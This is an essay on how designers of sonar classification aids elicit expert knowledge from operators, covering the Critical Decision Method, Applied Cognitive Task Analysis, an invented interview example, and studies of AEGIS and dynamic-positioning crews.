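# Expert Knowledge Elicitation for Sonar Decision Support: What Operators' Accounts Can and Cannot Tell Designers

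## Sonar classification and the reasons for asking experts

Sonar, short for sound navigation and ranging, is the use of sound to find, identify and follow objects under water. Navies depend on it because sound travels farther through the sea than any other form of energy. A sonar operator listens through headphones, watches a display of the same sound, and tries to work out what is making it, which may be a tanker, a fishing boat, a whale or a submarine. The sonar team calls the source a "contact" until they have fully identified it. Classification is deciding what kind of thing the contact is, at any level of detail from "ship or animal" to a named vessel.

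Engineers are building software to help with sonar classification, and some start by interviewing experienced operators about how they do it. Such software counts as decision support, or an aid, as long as a person still makes the decision. There are good reasons to hold these interviews, but operators may not describe their work as they actually do it, and their methods may be a poor model for a machine.

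### From a sound to a tactical picture

An active sonar sends out a pulse of sound, called a "ping", and picks up the echoes. The direction of an echo gives the object's bearing, and the delay gives its range. Sound travels about 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so an echo that returns after four seconds comes from an object three kilometres away. Active sonar can also find a target that makes no noise, an advantage that *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection* (2025) stresses. However, an enemy can hear the ping and locate the ship that sent it.

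Passive sonar only listens. It does not reveal the listener, but it gives a bearing and no range, as Chen (2007) explains in *Interface Design for Sonobuoy Systems*, a thesis on displays for Canadian patrol aircraft. A submarine crew that wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to prefer passive sonar.

Operators examine passive sound in two main ways. Broadband analysis adds up the energy from each direction over a wide range of frequencies and shows it as a "waterfall", in which each new line of data pushes the older lines down the screen and a steady source leaves a trace. Narrowband analysis splits the sound into separate frequencies. Each pump or motor hums at its own frequency, and these tones together form a signature that an operator can compare with a database. Often the display shows only some of the harmonics, which are multiples of a base frequency, and the base frequency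 itself is off the screen. Lines at 100, 150 and 200 hertz, for instance, point to a source at 50. The operator has to group the lines, work out the base frequency, and use it to identify a machine and then a vessel. Matthews, Bos and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling the Effectiveness of Tools to Assist Sonar Operators*, argued that automated aids might be worth having because this work is laborious.

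In *All at Sea with User Interfaces*, a review of submarine control rooms, Fay, Stanton and Roberts divide sonar work into detection, classification, localisation and tracking. In practice, localisation relies on classification. To locate a contact from bearings alone, the team uses target motion analysis, in which an operator looks for a course, speed and range that would fit the bearings so far. Several combinations usually fit, so an independent estimate of speed is valuable. To estimate speed from the propeller, the operator uses a process called DEMON to recover the shaft's rotation rate, then divides that rate by the number of turns this type of vessel needs per knot.

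The operator's classification gives the type of vessel. In an illustrative case, a contact's shaft turns 120 times a minute, and the operator has classed it as a type that needs 10 turns per knot, which gives an estimated speed of 12 knots. If the vessel actually needs 15 turns per knot, its speed is only 8 knots. A faster ship must be farther away to produce the same change in bearing, so, all else equal, the wrong class would place this contact at 1.5 times its true distance. Fay and colleagues point out that the combat system does not check the operator's classification, so nothing on the screen would flag the mistake. The solution then goes into the tactical picture, the shared plot of everything around the submarine, which the officer in charge relies on for both safety and tactics.

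### Who makes the classification

Fay and colleagues describe a British layout in which sonar operators sit in a separate, quiet sound room and pass bearings and speeds to the target motion analysts in the control room, where the Officer of the Watch leads the team. Aaron Amick, a retired US Navy sonarman, describes the arrangement on American submarines in TWZ's *How Submarine Sonarmen Tirelessly Hunt For Enemies They Can’t Even See*. A sonar supervisor, usually the most experienced operator, stands behind the others and looks for what they have missed. The supervisor also works out an independent solution to check the work of the team at the fire control computers.

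Amick splits classification into two steps. On hearing a contact, the operator first forms an impression of what it is, such as sea life, a merchant ship, a trawler, a warship or a submarine. The operator then spends 30 to 45 seconds analyzing the engine, pumps and propeller, and either confirms the impression or replaces it.

On Canadian frigates, more people share the judgement. Matthews and Webb (2001), in *Function analysis of AN/SQS-510 hull mounted sonar*, found that the operator creates a track and gives it a first label, the sonar control supervisor verifies it, and the supervisor and the anti-submarine warfare commander settle ambiguous cases together. An operator could realistically handle three or four contacts for any length of time. On the ships that Chen studied, sensor operators could not see the tactical display, whereas the whole tactical crew of a patrol aircraft shared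 that information. A designer who interviews only one of these people will therefore hear about only part of a decision, and which part depends on the vessel.

### Why the evidence is ambiguous

Rain, shipping, fish and ice make the sea noisy, and modern vessels are quiet enough that their sound may reach the operator only in faint, broken traces. *Performance during a Task That Simulates Passive Sonar Operator Duties*, a laboratory study, found that errors rose when the display showed many signals and the signals were weakest.

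Water also bends sound. Sound travels about 3 metres a second faster for each degree Celsius of warming, 1.7 for each hundred metres of depth, and 1.3 for each part per thousand of added salt. In the open ocean, these changes form layers that a crew can measure and, to some extent, predict. Near a coast, where rivers, currents and surface heating mix the water, Chen calls the pattern irregular and unpredictable. A submarine captain who knows this will hide in noisy or acoustically difficult water.

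A submarine crew below periscope depth cannot look outside to check a sonar classification. *Feature perception in broadband sonar analysis* (2021) attributes the analyst's shifting uncertainty to this lack of an outside view. McCabe, Baber and Stone (2020), in *Classifying Vessels Using Broadband Sonar*, describe classification as inherently uncertain, with errors that can be fatal.

The lack of feedback is probably the most serious difficulty in learning from operators. Unlike a doctor, who may eventually see the biopsy, a sonar operator often never finds out what a contact was, because nobody on board has ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the answer. Chen links this lack of feedback to attention, which tends to flag on a long watch when no one can tell operators how well they are doing. It also affects expertise, because much of the extensive practice operators get over years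 at sea comes without correction.

### What an aid can do

Aids differ in how much they leave to the operator. A filtering aid changes which data the operator sees. The EZ-grams, experimental displays from around 2000 that Chen reviews, included icons that hid low-priority data so that the rest would stand out. If the rule for "low priority" is wrong, the aid hides relevant evidence before the operator can weigh it.

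A recommending aid gives the operator an answer to accept or reject, typically a vessel type with a confidence score. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) criticizes such outputs for omitting both the acoustic features behind the answer and the effect of the surroundings on the recording. An explaining aid is meant to supply this kind of information. In *Future human-system interaction techniques to influence perceived trust*, McCabe (2024) developed VINAS, an explaining aid that presents an automatic classifier's reasons in terms drawn from interviews with experts.

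A system that makes decisions itself acts without waiting for anyone to agree. The AN/SQS-510, the Canadian hull sonar that Matthews and Webb analysed, has a mode that creates tracks automatically, but that is a decision about detection only. A system that decided a contact's class and sent it straight to the tactical picture would go much further and would no longer be decision support.

Designers need different things from experts depending on whether they are building a recommender, an explanation or a filter. They can train a recommender on recordings without ever speaking to an operator. But an explanation has to use terms that operators recognise, and designing a filter requires knowing what operators can safely ignore. Designers probably have to ask operators to learn either.

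### What there is to elicit

Knowledge elicitation covers the structured ways of getting experts to reveal what they know and how they use it. It belongs to cognitive task analysis, the wider family of methods for describing the thinking a task requires. In *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods*, Leu and Abbass (2018) argue for elicitation on the grounds that researchers can observe and measure the weather or an aircraft but cannot ask it why it behaved as it did, whereas they can ask the pilot. They describe elicitation as the first of three stages, followed by analyzing the material and then representing it in a form that other people or a computer can use.

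Asking experts is difficult because some of their knowledge is tacit. It shows in how they perform, but they do not, or cannot, readily state it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named the idea. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still go on cycling. Recognition works similarly. We pick out a familiar face at a glance, yet any description we give would fit millions of other people. British police at the time kept a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, and even then the picture was only one clue among others.

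Polanyi argued that we attend to the whole while relying on the parts, and that a part changes character when we focus on it alone. If that holds for sonar, an operator could list every cue correctly and someone using the list might still fail to recognize what the operator does. However, Polanyi drew mostly on everyday examples and the psychology of perception. He also thought that analysis can make some of the parts explicit, and that it deepens understanding when the learner puts them back together.

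A good deal of what experts leave out is nowhere near so deep. A sociologist of science, Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed Western physicists who for some 20 years could not match a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after something sets it vibrating. A Glasgow group managed it in June 1999, with a Moscow physicist at work beside them. Collins sorted what passes between people in such visits into five kinds:

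- knowledge that its holder conceals, or has no room to publish;
- knowledge that goes unsaid because one side does not think to mention it and the other does not know to ask;
- things a person can point to or demonstrate but not convey in words;
- habits that matter without anyone having noticed that they do;
- abilities, such as forming sentences in one's own language, that people exercise without knowing how.

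Collins's later scheme divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that "relational" knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", and it can be made explicit fairly easily. "Somatic" knowledge is held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Scientists could in principle spell it out, even if the cyclist cannot. "Collective" knowledge depends on living in a society and sharing its sense of what is appropriate, and Collins sees no way at present to make it explicit.

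It is useful for designers to distinguish knowledge that operators have simply not stated from knowledge that is hard to put into words. Chen's interviews contain both. The routines for declaring a contact "hot", which means that the team can give its bearing, were largely informal, but the operators could describe them when asked. On the screen, they basically looked for whatever did not fit in, a description that may be perfectly accurate but is almost useless to a programmer. Better questions will recover the first kind of knowledge. For the second, researchers use special techniques such as the Critical Decision Method, in which an operator goes through one real incident repeatedly, and the repertory grid, in which the operator compares recordings.

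### Why designers ask

Manuals leave out much of the job. Amick writes that once a hunt is under way, there is "no procedure or checklist to follow". Matthews and Webb drafted a list of the AN/SQS-510's functions from its specifications and training material, then took it to a defence scientist and later to five navy people: two trainers, a serving supervisor and two operators. The list included the sonar's automatic detection, but they learned only from the interviews that crews did not use it. It produced too many false tracks, and operators had to check and delete each one by hand, which took them away from finding contacts of their own.

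That case also illustrates what may be the strongest practical reason for asking operators, which is that they abandon tools that do not fit their work. Chen's interviewees had encountered a target motion tool that needed the target to hold steady, which an enemy captain has no reason to do. Interviews before design might have caught both problems cheaply. They may do less about distrust of artificial intelligence, which Facino, Vladescu and Lutteroth, in *An underwater passive acoustic serious game to research empathetic artificial intelligence*, name as a major obstacle to its use in sonar.

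The shortage of labelled recordings for a machine to learn from is another reason to ask experts, though a weaker one than it was. *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) surveys public collections of ship noise, starting with 2.8 hours in 2016 and 47 hours in 2021 and ending with its own 4,521 hours from six stations off British Columbia. Collections can grow this much because large ships broadcast their identity, type and position by radio, and software can match the broadcasts to the sound. *From Continuous Deployment to Queryable Dataset* (2026) describes a similar process for archives of a terabyte and more.

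The method cannot label submerged submarines, because they make no such broadcast, and one of the six ONCship stations has no ship labels. The sounds also remain hard to classify. Using a simple classifier with features learned from ONCship and general audio, Cao and colleagues classified 62% of recordings correctly on a standard test with four vessel types, though that tests the features more than the best possible accuracy. For merchant shipping near a well-instrumented coast, a shortage of labelled recordings is no longer much of a reason to interview experts, but it still is for the contacts that navies care about most. Even a perfect label only identifies the ship, and a designer also needs to know which decisions operators find hard and what would help.

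Researchers often interview only a few people. Chen spoke to two operators, and McCabe and colleagues based their 2020 suggestions for an aid on one expert and one accident report. That is enough to find a missing routine or an unusable tool, but it is very little evidence for deciding what a machine should do.

### Three inferences from an interview to a machine

To get from an interview to a design, an engineer has to make three inferences, and each can fail without the others.

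The first inference is from what an operator says to what the operator did. Suppose an operator recalls, a year later, identifying a trawler by its uneven propeller beat. The briefing before the voyage had warned of trawlers in that area, and the operator may have decided that the contact was a trawler before any beat was audible. This is plausible because Chen concluded that the operator's existing expectation seemed to be the most important cue. An engineer who accepted the operator's account would build a detector for propeller beats and leave out the briefing.

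An operator's accurate description of a method does not show that the method works. In 2015, sonar operators on a Royal Navy submarine analysed the sound of the fishing vessel *Karen* and classed it as a merchant ship, and the submarine then passed close enough to damage its nets. After most errors, the contact simply leaves and nobody learns what it was, so the operator keeps the rule behind the mistake and passes it on to an interviewer as expertise.

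The last inference is from what works now to what a machine should do. On the AN/SQS-510, operators look for a sequence of three echoes before they treat a signal as a contact. If this rule works well, part of the reason may be that it reduces the load on an operator who can manage only three or four contacts at once. A computer doesn't have that limit. It could store every faint single echo and compare it with thousands of others, so an engineer who copied the three-echo rule into software might build in a human constraint and discard evidence that the machine could have used.

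## How an interview about a past incident is carried out

A Critical Decision Method (CDM) interview about one difficult incident takes about two hours. By the end, the interviewer should know what happened and in what order, where events could have gone differently, and what the expert remembers thinking at those moments.

### From critical incidents to critical decisions

The idea of studying a job through its unusual moments goes back to John Flanagan, a psychologist who worked on selecting aircrew for the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War. In *The critical incident technique*, Flanagan (1954) described how to collect reports of events in which someone did a job outstandingly well or badly. He chose extremes because he thought people could identify them more accurately than behaviour closer to the average (quoted in University of Warwick, *Critical Incidents*, 2013). From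 enough of these reports, an investigator could work out what the job required.

Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed the CDM in the 1980s while studying fire commanders, according to *Critical Decision Method*, a short history on Klein's website. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes the CDM as in some ways an extension of Flanagan's technique. Flanagan's investigators wanted to know what a person did and whether it succeeded, whereas a CDM interviewer mainly wants to know how the person understood the situation.

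Brown, Power and Gore (2024) add in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, a guide for management researchers, that the CDM interviewer does not judge whether the expert chose correctly, so even a faultless interview can record a bad method.

### Choosing the incident

The interviewer should first learn the basics of the job. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, recalls a study of aerial photograph interpreters in which background reading came before the interviews, because asking an expert "What is limestone?" would have wasted everyone's time.

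Klein and MacGregor favor asking about non-routine events because experts do routine work so automatically that they can say little about it. A completely new problem would show how experts reason in general, but they would be novices at it. Between the two are hard cases that only an experienced person could have handled, "where expertise is stretched far enough to become visible". Researchers could in theory ask experts to think aloud during such cases, but they can't schedule emergencies, and people in the middle of one are usually unwilling to describe their thinking as they work.

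The interviewers also prefer recent incidents, usually from the previous three months, but they are flexible. Klein and MacGregor thought that people remembered critical incidents well even after a year or more, because the events were vivid and people had kept thinking and talking about them. Their sample interview is about a tanker fire 18 months earlier. Whether such memories are accurate has to be tested in experiments. Most sonar contacts are much less memorable than a tanker fire, so choosing recent cases is probably more important in sonar than it was for firefighters.

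Brown and colleagues also require that the interviewee made the decision and that their actions affected the outcome. On a frigate, where the operator and supervisor share the classification, an interviewer may need to speak to both. Mistakes are useful too, because they can show what knowledge the task needed. For a first visit, Hoffman offers a shorter version, the Recent Case Walkthrough, which starts from the expert's latest problem and helps the interviewer learn the job.

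### The story and the timeline

The expert first tells the whole story. The interviewer takes notes and speaks only to clarify a point or bring the expert back to the incident. Klein and MacGregor found that this made the interviewer a listener rather than an interrogator. It also records the expert's own version before any question can shape it.

The interviewer then tells the story back and asks the expert to correct it. Together they arrange the events on a timeline, and the expert often draws a map. The order of events matters more than exact clock times. Where written records exist, the interviewer can check some details against them, as Klein and MacGregor suggest doing with fire department reports. A sonar log or recording could serve the same purpose. Brown and colleagues recommend also asking what happened before the apparent beginning and after the apparent end. The first question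 is essential in sonar because it can bring out an earlier briefing.

Next the interviewer looks for decision points, moments when someone could have taken a different course. In work that Brown and colleagues describe, one researcher asked emergency commanders to imagine a film of the incident and name its key scenes. Klein and MacGregor count both the alternatives that the expert considered at the time and those that a less experienced person might have chosen. An interviewer can therefore mark a decision point where the expert was not aware of making a decision.

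### The probes

At each decision point, the interviewer asks follow-up questions called probes. Klein and MacGregor list eight kinds, with examples from their studies of firefighters, tank officers and military command staff.

| Probe | What the interviewer wants to learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Other ways to read the situation or to act | Which of three harnesses or straps to use in a rescue |
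| Cues | What the expert saw, heard or otherwise sensed | The colour of smoke, as a sign of how hot the fire was |
| Causal factors | What governed how events would develop | The construction of a roof, which affected whether a crew could go onto it |
| Goal shifts | A radical change of aim | Giving up on putting out a fire and evacuating the residents |
| Analogues | Earlier incidents that came to mind | A billboard that once fell when its supports burned, which led a commander to move a crowd back |
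| Errors | Misjudgements that the expert admits | A tank officer's failure to sense what the enemy could see |
| Hypotheticals | What might have happened otherwise | The likely result if a wildfire crew had not taken some action |
| Missing data | Information the expert wanted and lacked | More specific data on where the enemy was |

Interviewers don't use all of these questions every time. The researchers asked data analysts nothing about perception, but they questioned paramedics closely about how they recognised heart attacks, sometimes before the standard symptoms appeared. The resulting list of cues became the basis for a training video. Sonar classification is more like the paramedics' task because the operator also has to identify a hidden cause from faint signs.

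Brown and colleagues add probes about uncertainty, such as how sure the expert was and whether the information seemed reliable and relevant. They end with "what if" questions about how a novice might have acted and what the expert would now do differently. The interviews can produce a lot of material. One of Brown and colleagues' main examples, a study of 31 emergency commanders, ran to more than 51 hours.

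### The theory behind the probes

The probes reflect the recognition-primed decision model, a theory of how experts decide. In this model, an expert first recognises a situation as typical of some kind, and so knows which goals are achievable, which cues to watch, what to expect next and what people normally do in such a case. Klein and his colleagues proposed the model as an alternative to textbook decision analysis, in which a person lists every option, estimates the value and probability of each possible outcome, and picks the option with the highest expected value. They had found that experienced commanders rarely reported considering more than one option.

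Klein and MacGregor describe three forms of the model:

- **Automatic.** The expert recognises the situation and acts. A commander realises that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor of an apartment building, and calls a second alarm.
- **Verified.** The expert imagines carrying out the usual response before ordering it. The leader of a rescue team knows what to do but runs through it mentally once or twice.
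- **Serial.** The expert finds a fault in the usual response, and either changes it or goes on to the next most typical one. A commander trying to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass rejected two standard pieces of equipment, thought of a ladder belt, imagined using it, and then did so.

Even in the serial case, the commander never compared two options side by side.

The model is mainly about choosing an action, so sonar classification corresponds mostly to its first step, recognition. Amick's two steps, an impression and then a check, resemble the model's verified form, except that the check applies to the label instead of a plan.

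Probes based on a theory may elicit accounts that fit the theory even when the person didn't think that way during the incident. If an interviewer asks which earlier case an incident resembled, most people will come up with one, whether or not they thought of it at the time. The coding has the same problem, because Klein and MacGregor took its categories from the recognition-primed model and the competing analytic model. Two of their warnings about other methods also apply to the CDM. "Why" questions can lead people to explain more of their thinking than they really know, and people given a ready-made structure may think it more complete than it is.

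An interview could still contradict the model. The expert tells the story before hearing any probes, the interviewer asks what other options the expert considered, and the coding scheme has a category for comparing options side by side. These safeguards do more to support the claim that experts seldom compare options than they do to support any claim about cues. Klein and MacGregor admit that cues were especially hard to obtain for recognitional decisions, because the expert was less conscious of them. So if the model is right, the interview is weakest on the quick recognitions that a sonar designer would most like to understand.

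A Critical Decision Method (CDM) study that concludes that sonar operators "recognise typical patterns" seems to deserve little weight, because the interview questions suggest that answer. A specific detail that the interviewer could not have suggested, such as an odd rhythm in one type of engine, is better evidence of what the operator knows.

Wong (2003) notes in *Critical Decision Method data analysis* that the main publications on the CDM contain little guidance on analysing transcripts, and that an analyst who starts with fixed expectations can miss important insights. Wong's alternative, Emergent Themes Analysis, is a systematic way of sorting transcripts so that the themes come from the material. This should help with the coding, but it can't undo the effect of a leading question in the interview.

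### From the transcript to a table

In the firefighter studies, the analysts rebuilt each story from notes and tapes, divided it into decision points and coded each one. They recorded, for example, whether the commander had weighed options one at a time or together, and how long the decision took. Klein and MacGregor call this analysis "largely inferential". The analysts also tracked how the commander's understanding changed. They coded a change as an "elaboration" if new information made the existing goals more specific, and as a "shift" if it led the commander to replace them.

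The most useful product for designers is usually a decision requirements table, which leaves out most of the story and keeps what the task demands. Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997), in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, adapted such tables to include columns for the difficult element, why it is difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies that experts use. One row covers finding victims in a burning building. The noise makes this hard, and novices sometimes mistake their own breathing for a victim's. Experienced firefighters and their partners stop, hold their breath and listen.

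A table for designers also needs a column for what could improve the decision. Klein and MacGregor's interview guide includes a question about what training, knowledge or information could have improved a poor decision. Sometimes a new system would not help. One sponsor abandoned its plan for an expert system, a program meant to reproduce an expert's reasoning, after reading short case studies of how data analysts worked.

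### An invented example

The following interview is invented, and so are all the quotations in it. A submarine sonar operator describes a contact that the operator first called a merchant ship and later a fishing vessel. The interviewer and operator agree on this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:45 | At the change of watch, the previous operator mentions merchant ships in a lane to the north. |
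| 02:10 | The operator hears a steady propeller beat to the north. |
| 02:14 | The operator classes the contact as a merchant ship, and the supervisor agrees. |
| 02:31 | The operator notices that the propeller's rate has changed twice, and listens again. |
| 02:41 | The operator hears what sounds like a winch and changes the class to fishing vessel. |

The operator's story began at 02:10. The 01:45 entry appeared only when the interviewer asked what had happened earlier. The interviewer then used three probes:

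- **Cue, at 02:31.** What made you listen again? "The revs wouldn't settle. A merchant sets her revs and leaves them."
- **Hypothetical, at 02:14.** What would you have called it if nobody had mentioned merchant ships? "Probably still a merchant, but I'd have given it longer. Everything up there had been a merchant all night."
- **Missing data, at 02:31.** What did you want to know that you couldn't see? "Its revs for the last half hour, on one line. I was keeping them in my head."

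The analyst uses these answers to write one row of a decision requirements table. The row is shown vertically here, with the operator's words in one column and the analyst's in the other.

| Part of the row | Operator's words | Analyst's words |
|---|---|---|
| Hard decision | None | Deciding whether a contact already classed as a merchant ship needs a new class |
| Why it is hard | "Everything up there had been a merchant all night" | Expectations from the change of watch delay a second look |
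| Cue | "The revs wouldn't settle" | Propeller rate varies over several minutes |
| Strategy | "A merchant sets her revs and leaves them" | Treat a varying rate as a sign of a fishing vessel |
| Common error | None | Keeping the first label after the evidence has changed |
| What would help | "Its revs for the last half hour, on one line" | A graph of propeller rate for each contact, with an alert when the rate varies |

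In several places, the analyst claims more than the operator said. The operator said that merchant ships keep a steady rate, but never said that an unsteady rate means a fishing vessel. According to the timeline, it was the winch that suggested fishing. A merchant ship slowing down to pick up a pilot would also change its rate, and software that followed the analyst's strategy would misclassify it as a fishing vessel.

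The proposed alert is the analyst's idea as well. The operator asked for a graph, which leaves the judgement to the person looking at it. An alert requires someone to decide how much variation is too much, and the operator gave no limit in the interview. The "common error" is also uncertain because it assumes that the second label was correct. Nobody saw the vessel, so the operator may have been right at 02:14 and wrong at 02:41.

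If the two columns were merged, as in an ordinary table, a design team could easily mistake the whole row for expert knowledge. Hoffman's interview form helps prevent this by recording each answer beside the probe that prompted it and the timeline entry it concerns. The analyst can also show the operator the finished row. Klein and MacGregor report that their interviewees were almost always pleased with the accuracy of the written accounts. This suggests that misunderstandings were rare, but an expert who has misremembered an event will approve an account that repeats the mistake.

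### A quicker alternative

A CDM study takes time and skilled interviewers. Militello and colleagues developed Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) for designers of Navy training courses who have little of either. It has three parts. In the task diagram, the expert divides the job into three to six steps and says which need the most thought. In the knowledge audit, the interviewer goes through a list of things experts tend to do well, such as noticing what others miss, spotting anomalies and recognizing when equipment readings are misleading. The expert gives a real example of each, explains the cues and strategies involved, and says why a novice would struggle. In the simulation interview, the expert works through a prepared scenario and describes the actions, assessments and cues at each major event, along with the errors a novice might make.

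In a knowledge audit, experts can draw examples from any point in their careers, so ACTA depends less on a single event. Several experts can also respond to the same case in the simulation, whereas each CDM interviewee normally describes a different one. However, ACTA provides less detail about how one situation developed. Militello and colleagues suspected that its results were more superficial than the CDM's but did not measure the difference.

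One study compared Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) with unstructured interviews, using 23 graduate students who knew nothing about the jobs they would study. Twelve interviewed fire commanders, and eleven interviewed Navy electronic warfare technicians, who assess threats from signals and so do work somewhat similar to sonar. All the students attended a two-hour introduction. About half then had six hours of ACTA training, while the others planned their interviews however they liked. After the interviews, the students wrote tables and teaching material, and experienced people in each field rated this work.

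With ACTA, 93% of the table entries concerned thinking rather than plain facts or procedures. However, the researchers found surprisingly few differences between the two groups. The groups were small, and individual students varied widely. The untrained group had also learned during the introduction how to fill in the table, and some may have used it to plan their questions. Knowing what a finished table should contain may provide much of the benefit, but the study was too small to establish this.

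The difference between the two jobs was larger. For students using ACTA, raters judged 92% of the learning objectives accurate in firefighting but only 54% in electronic warfare. Militello and colleagues suspected that the technical language caused the errors, since the students often seemed to understand the point but word it incorrectly. The ratings were also not very reliable, as two electronic warfare instructors agreed on the accuracy of only 68% of the objectives. Sonar has at least as much jargon, so an interviewer who skips the preparation will probably have the same trouble.

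After the trial, the researchers simplified the simulation interview by removing a question about other ways to interpret the situation or act on it, because students got similar answers when they asked about novices' errors. Anyone using ACTA for sonar should probably put that question back, since classification consists largely of choosing between interpretations of the same sound.

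## What operators report about rules and uncertainty

Sonar operators learn many explicit rules in training. In the Royal Navy's *Basic Aural Analysis* course, they learn to recognise diesel roar, trawl noise and a rubbing shaft, to count shaft turns and propeller blades, and to tell when a vessel changes speed. In the Navy's *Basic Low Frequency Array* course, they learn how engines produce tones and how to work out the number of cylinders. Designers can get rules like these from an instructor. Interviews about difficult incidents are more useful for finding out what operators do when a rule gives no clear answer.

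This can happen even with simple arithmetic. In an invented example, the display shows a line at 10 hertz, the rate at which the crankshaft turns, and another at 30 hertz, the engine's total firing rate. In a four-stroke engine, each cylinder fires once every two turns, or 5 times a second here, so the engine has six cylinders. In a two-stroke engine, each cylinder fires on every turn, so the same lines mean three cylinders. The four-stroke engine should also produce a line at 5 hertz, but noise may hide it. The operator then has to choose between two engines, and perhaps two kinds of vessel, and cannot use the rule to do so.

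### Sonar experts on uncertain information

After reviewing what submarine crews need from automated systems, McCabe used CDM interviews to learn what broadband classification involves and how sonar experts deal with uncertain information in it. McCabe then used the repertory grid to compare experts with novices and other crew members. The CDM interviews helped to define the problem, but the content of VINAS came from the grid, whose terms it uses in its explanations. Good results with VINAS would therefore be little evidence that the experts had remembered their incidents correctly.

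This division of the work seems sensible because an operator looking back on an incident can explain why a decision was hard, but is probably better at describing a sound while listening to it.

In their 2020 paper, McCabe and colleagues went more directly from an interview to a proposal for an aid that would analyse past satellite reports from fishing vessels. A record of where these vessels usually work could help a submerged crew with an ambiguous contact, but it could also strengthen an operator's expectation of a trawler when the contact is something else. Designers would still need to find out how many operators lack this information and how often it would change a classification.

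Researchers have counted how operators say they reach decisions in two related jobs, naval air defence and the control of ships that hold their position automatically.

### Air defence on AEGIS cruisers

AEGIS is a US Navy system for tracking and shooting down aircraft and missiles, and a cruiser's officers run it from a room called the Combat Information Center. Like a sonar team, they often have to decide what a contact is before they can decide what to do about it. For *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) used the CDM to interview 31 experienced AEGIS personnel. The interviews produced accounts of 14 real incidents, in which the researchers identified 183 decisions.

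More than half of the decisions, 103, were about understanding the situation. The researchers coded all of these as either feature matching or story building. In feature matching, operators compared what they observed with situations they already knew, as a sonar operator might when recognising the tones of a familiar engine. In story building, they put together an explanation that accounted for the facts. For example, a sonar operator might hear a vessel slow down, turn back and start a winch, and conclude that it is hauling in a net.

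When choosing actions, the operators in the study generated 95% of their options by recognising what the situation called for, and they compared several options in only 5% of these decisions. Designers should not use the 95% figure as evidence about classification, because it describes how operators chose a response once they had some understanding of the contact.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, drew on this research to design a display for ships' commanders. They report that situation assessment was 87% feature matching and 12% story building. If those percentages refer to the 103 assessments, about 90 used feature matching and 12 used story building. That is almost one story per incident, and crews may have built those stories at the hardest moments. An aid that supported only feature matching would cover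 most assessments but could fail when the crew most needed help.

These percentages don't measure how often operators use each strategy on an ordinary watch. The 183 decisions came from only 14 incidents, and decisions within an incident share a crew, a ship and circumstances. The incidents were also real problems from the fleet, and routine contacts might produce a different mix of strategies. The interviews do show that experienced people report both strategies, which is reason enough for a designer to allow for both.

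The CDM's probes may also have steered the AEGIS personnel towards accounts of recognition. The original firefighter study is less open to this objection. Klein (1997) reports in *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance* that the researchers had expected commanders to compare a small number of options, and were surprised when the commanders reported no comparisons. The study covered more than 30 incidents and 156 decision points, and the commanders made over 80% of the decisions in less than a minute. A sonar operator may also reach a first classification that quickly, but can then keep listening to the same contact for much longer. I expect operators to compare candidate classifications more in that time, though the firefighter and AEGIS results do not establish whether they do.

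Morrison and colleagues also report tests in which commanders' teams worked through simulated coastal missions. In the recorded conversations, the teams mostly matched features and then chose among planned responses. These recordings support the interviews with evidence that does not depend on memory. But some teams mistakenly kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information, and some misjudged an aircraft by relying on old intelligence or on their assessment of a similar one. A designer who knew only that experts match features might build a system that speeds up these errors.

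### Operators who supervise automation

In dynamic positioning, a computer holds a vessel in place by controlling its propellers and thrusters. The operator mostly watches but has to act when something goes wrong. For *Understanding Human Decision Making During Critical Incidents in Dynamic Positioning*, Sorensen, Øvergård and Martinsen approached 42 candidates in Norway and interviewed 13 experienced operators, using CDM questions translated into Norwegian. Eleven operators described two incidents each and two described one, for a total of 24.

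In 19 of the incidents, the operator reported using experience of similar past decisions. In the other five, the operators all said they had been new to the operation, the vessel or their position on board. Sorensen and colleagues took the 19 incidents as a sign of recognition-primed decision making. This is a generous reading, since someone who carefully compared several options would also draw on past experience.

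The operators prevented an accident in all 24 incidents, including the five in which they lacked relevant experience. With no failures to compare, the study cannot show that recognition caused the good outcomes. Recognition might have made recovery faster or more likely, but testing this would require incidents that ended badly, or a simulator in which experienced and inexperienced people faced the same fault.

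Operators described uncertainty as a problem in 17 incidents, and in 19 they felt they had too little time to think. They set themselves a goal even when they did not fully understand what was wrong. All of them treated written procedures as the starting point, but they sometimes adapted a procedure and sometimes deliberately broke it, for reasons a manual probably would not contain. Some had also prepared on quiet watches by imagining faults and working out what they would do.

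In seven incidents, the operator had to take over because the automatic system had stopped working. In the other 17, the operator chose to take over, sometimes because they did not know what the system would do next. A sonar operator might set aside an automatic classifier for the same reason, even when its current answer was correct. An aid may therefore need to show when it is likely to change its answer and which conditions it handles badly.

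In a 2025 thesis, Lynch studied uncrewed ships, whose operators may be unable to feel the hull move or hear the engines. Lynch developed principles for design and training using the Schema World Action Research Method, an interview technique with separate questions about what people expected, what their surroundings showed them and what they did. Separate questions about expectations would also suit interviews with sonar operators.

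### Five ways of coping with uncertainty

*Coping with Uncertainty* (Lipshitz and Strauss, 1997) offers a more detailed scheme for what people do when they are unsure. The paper defines uncertainty as "a sense of doubt that blocks or delays action". Uncertainty in this sense is something a person feels, so two operators with the same display may be uncertain about different things, or one may feel no doubt at all.

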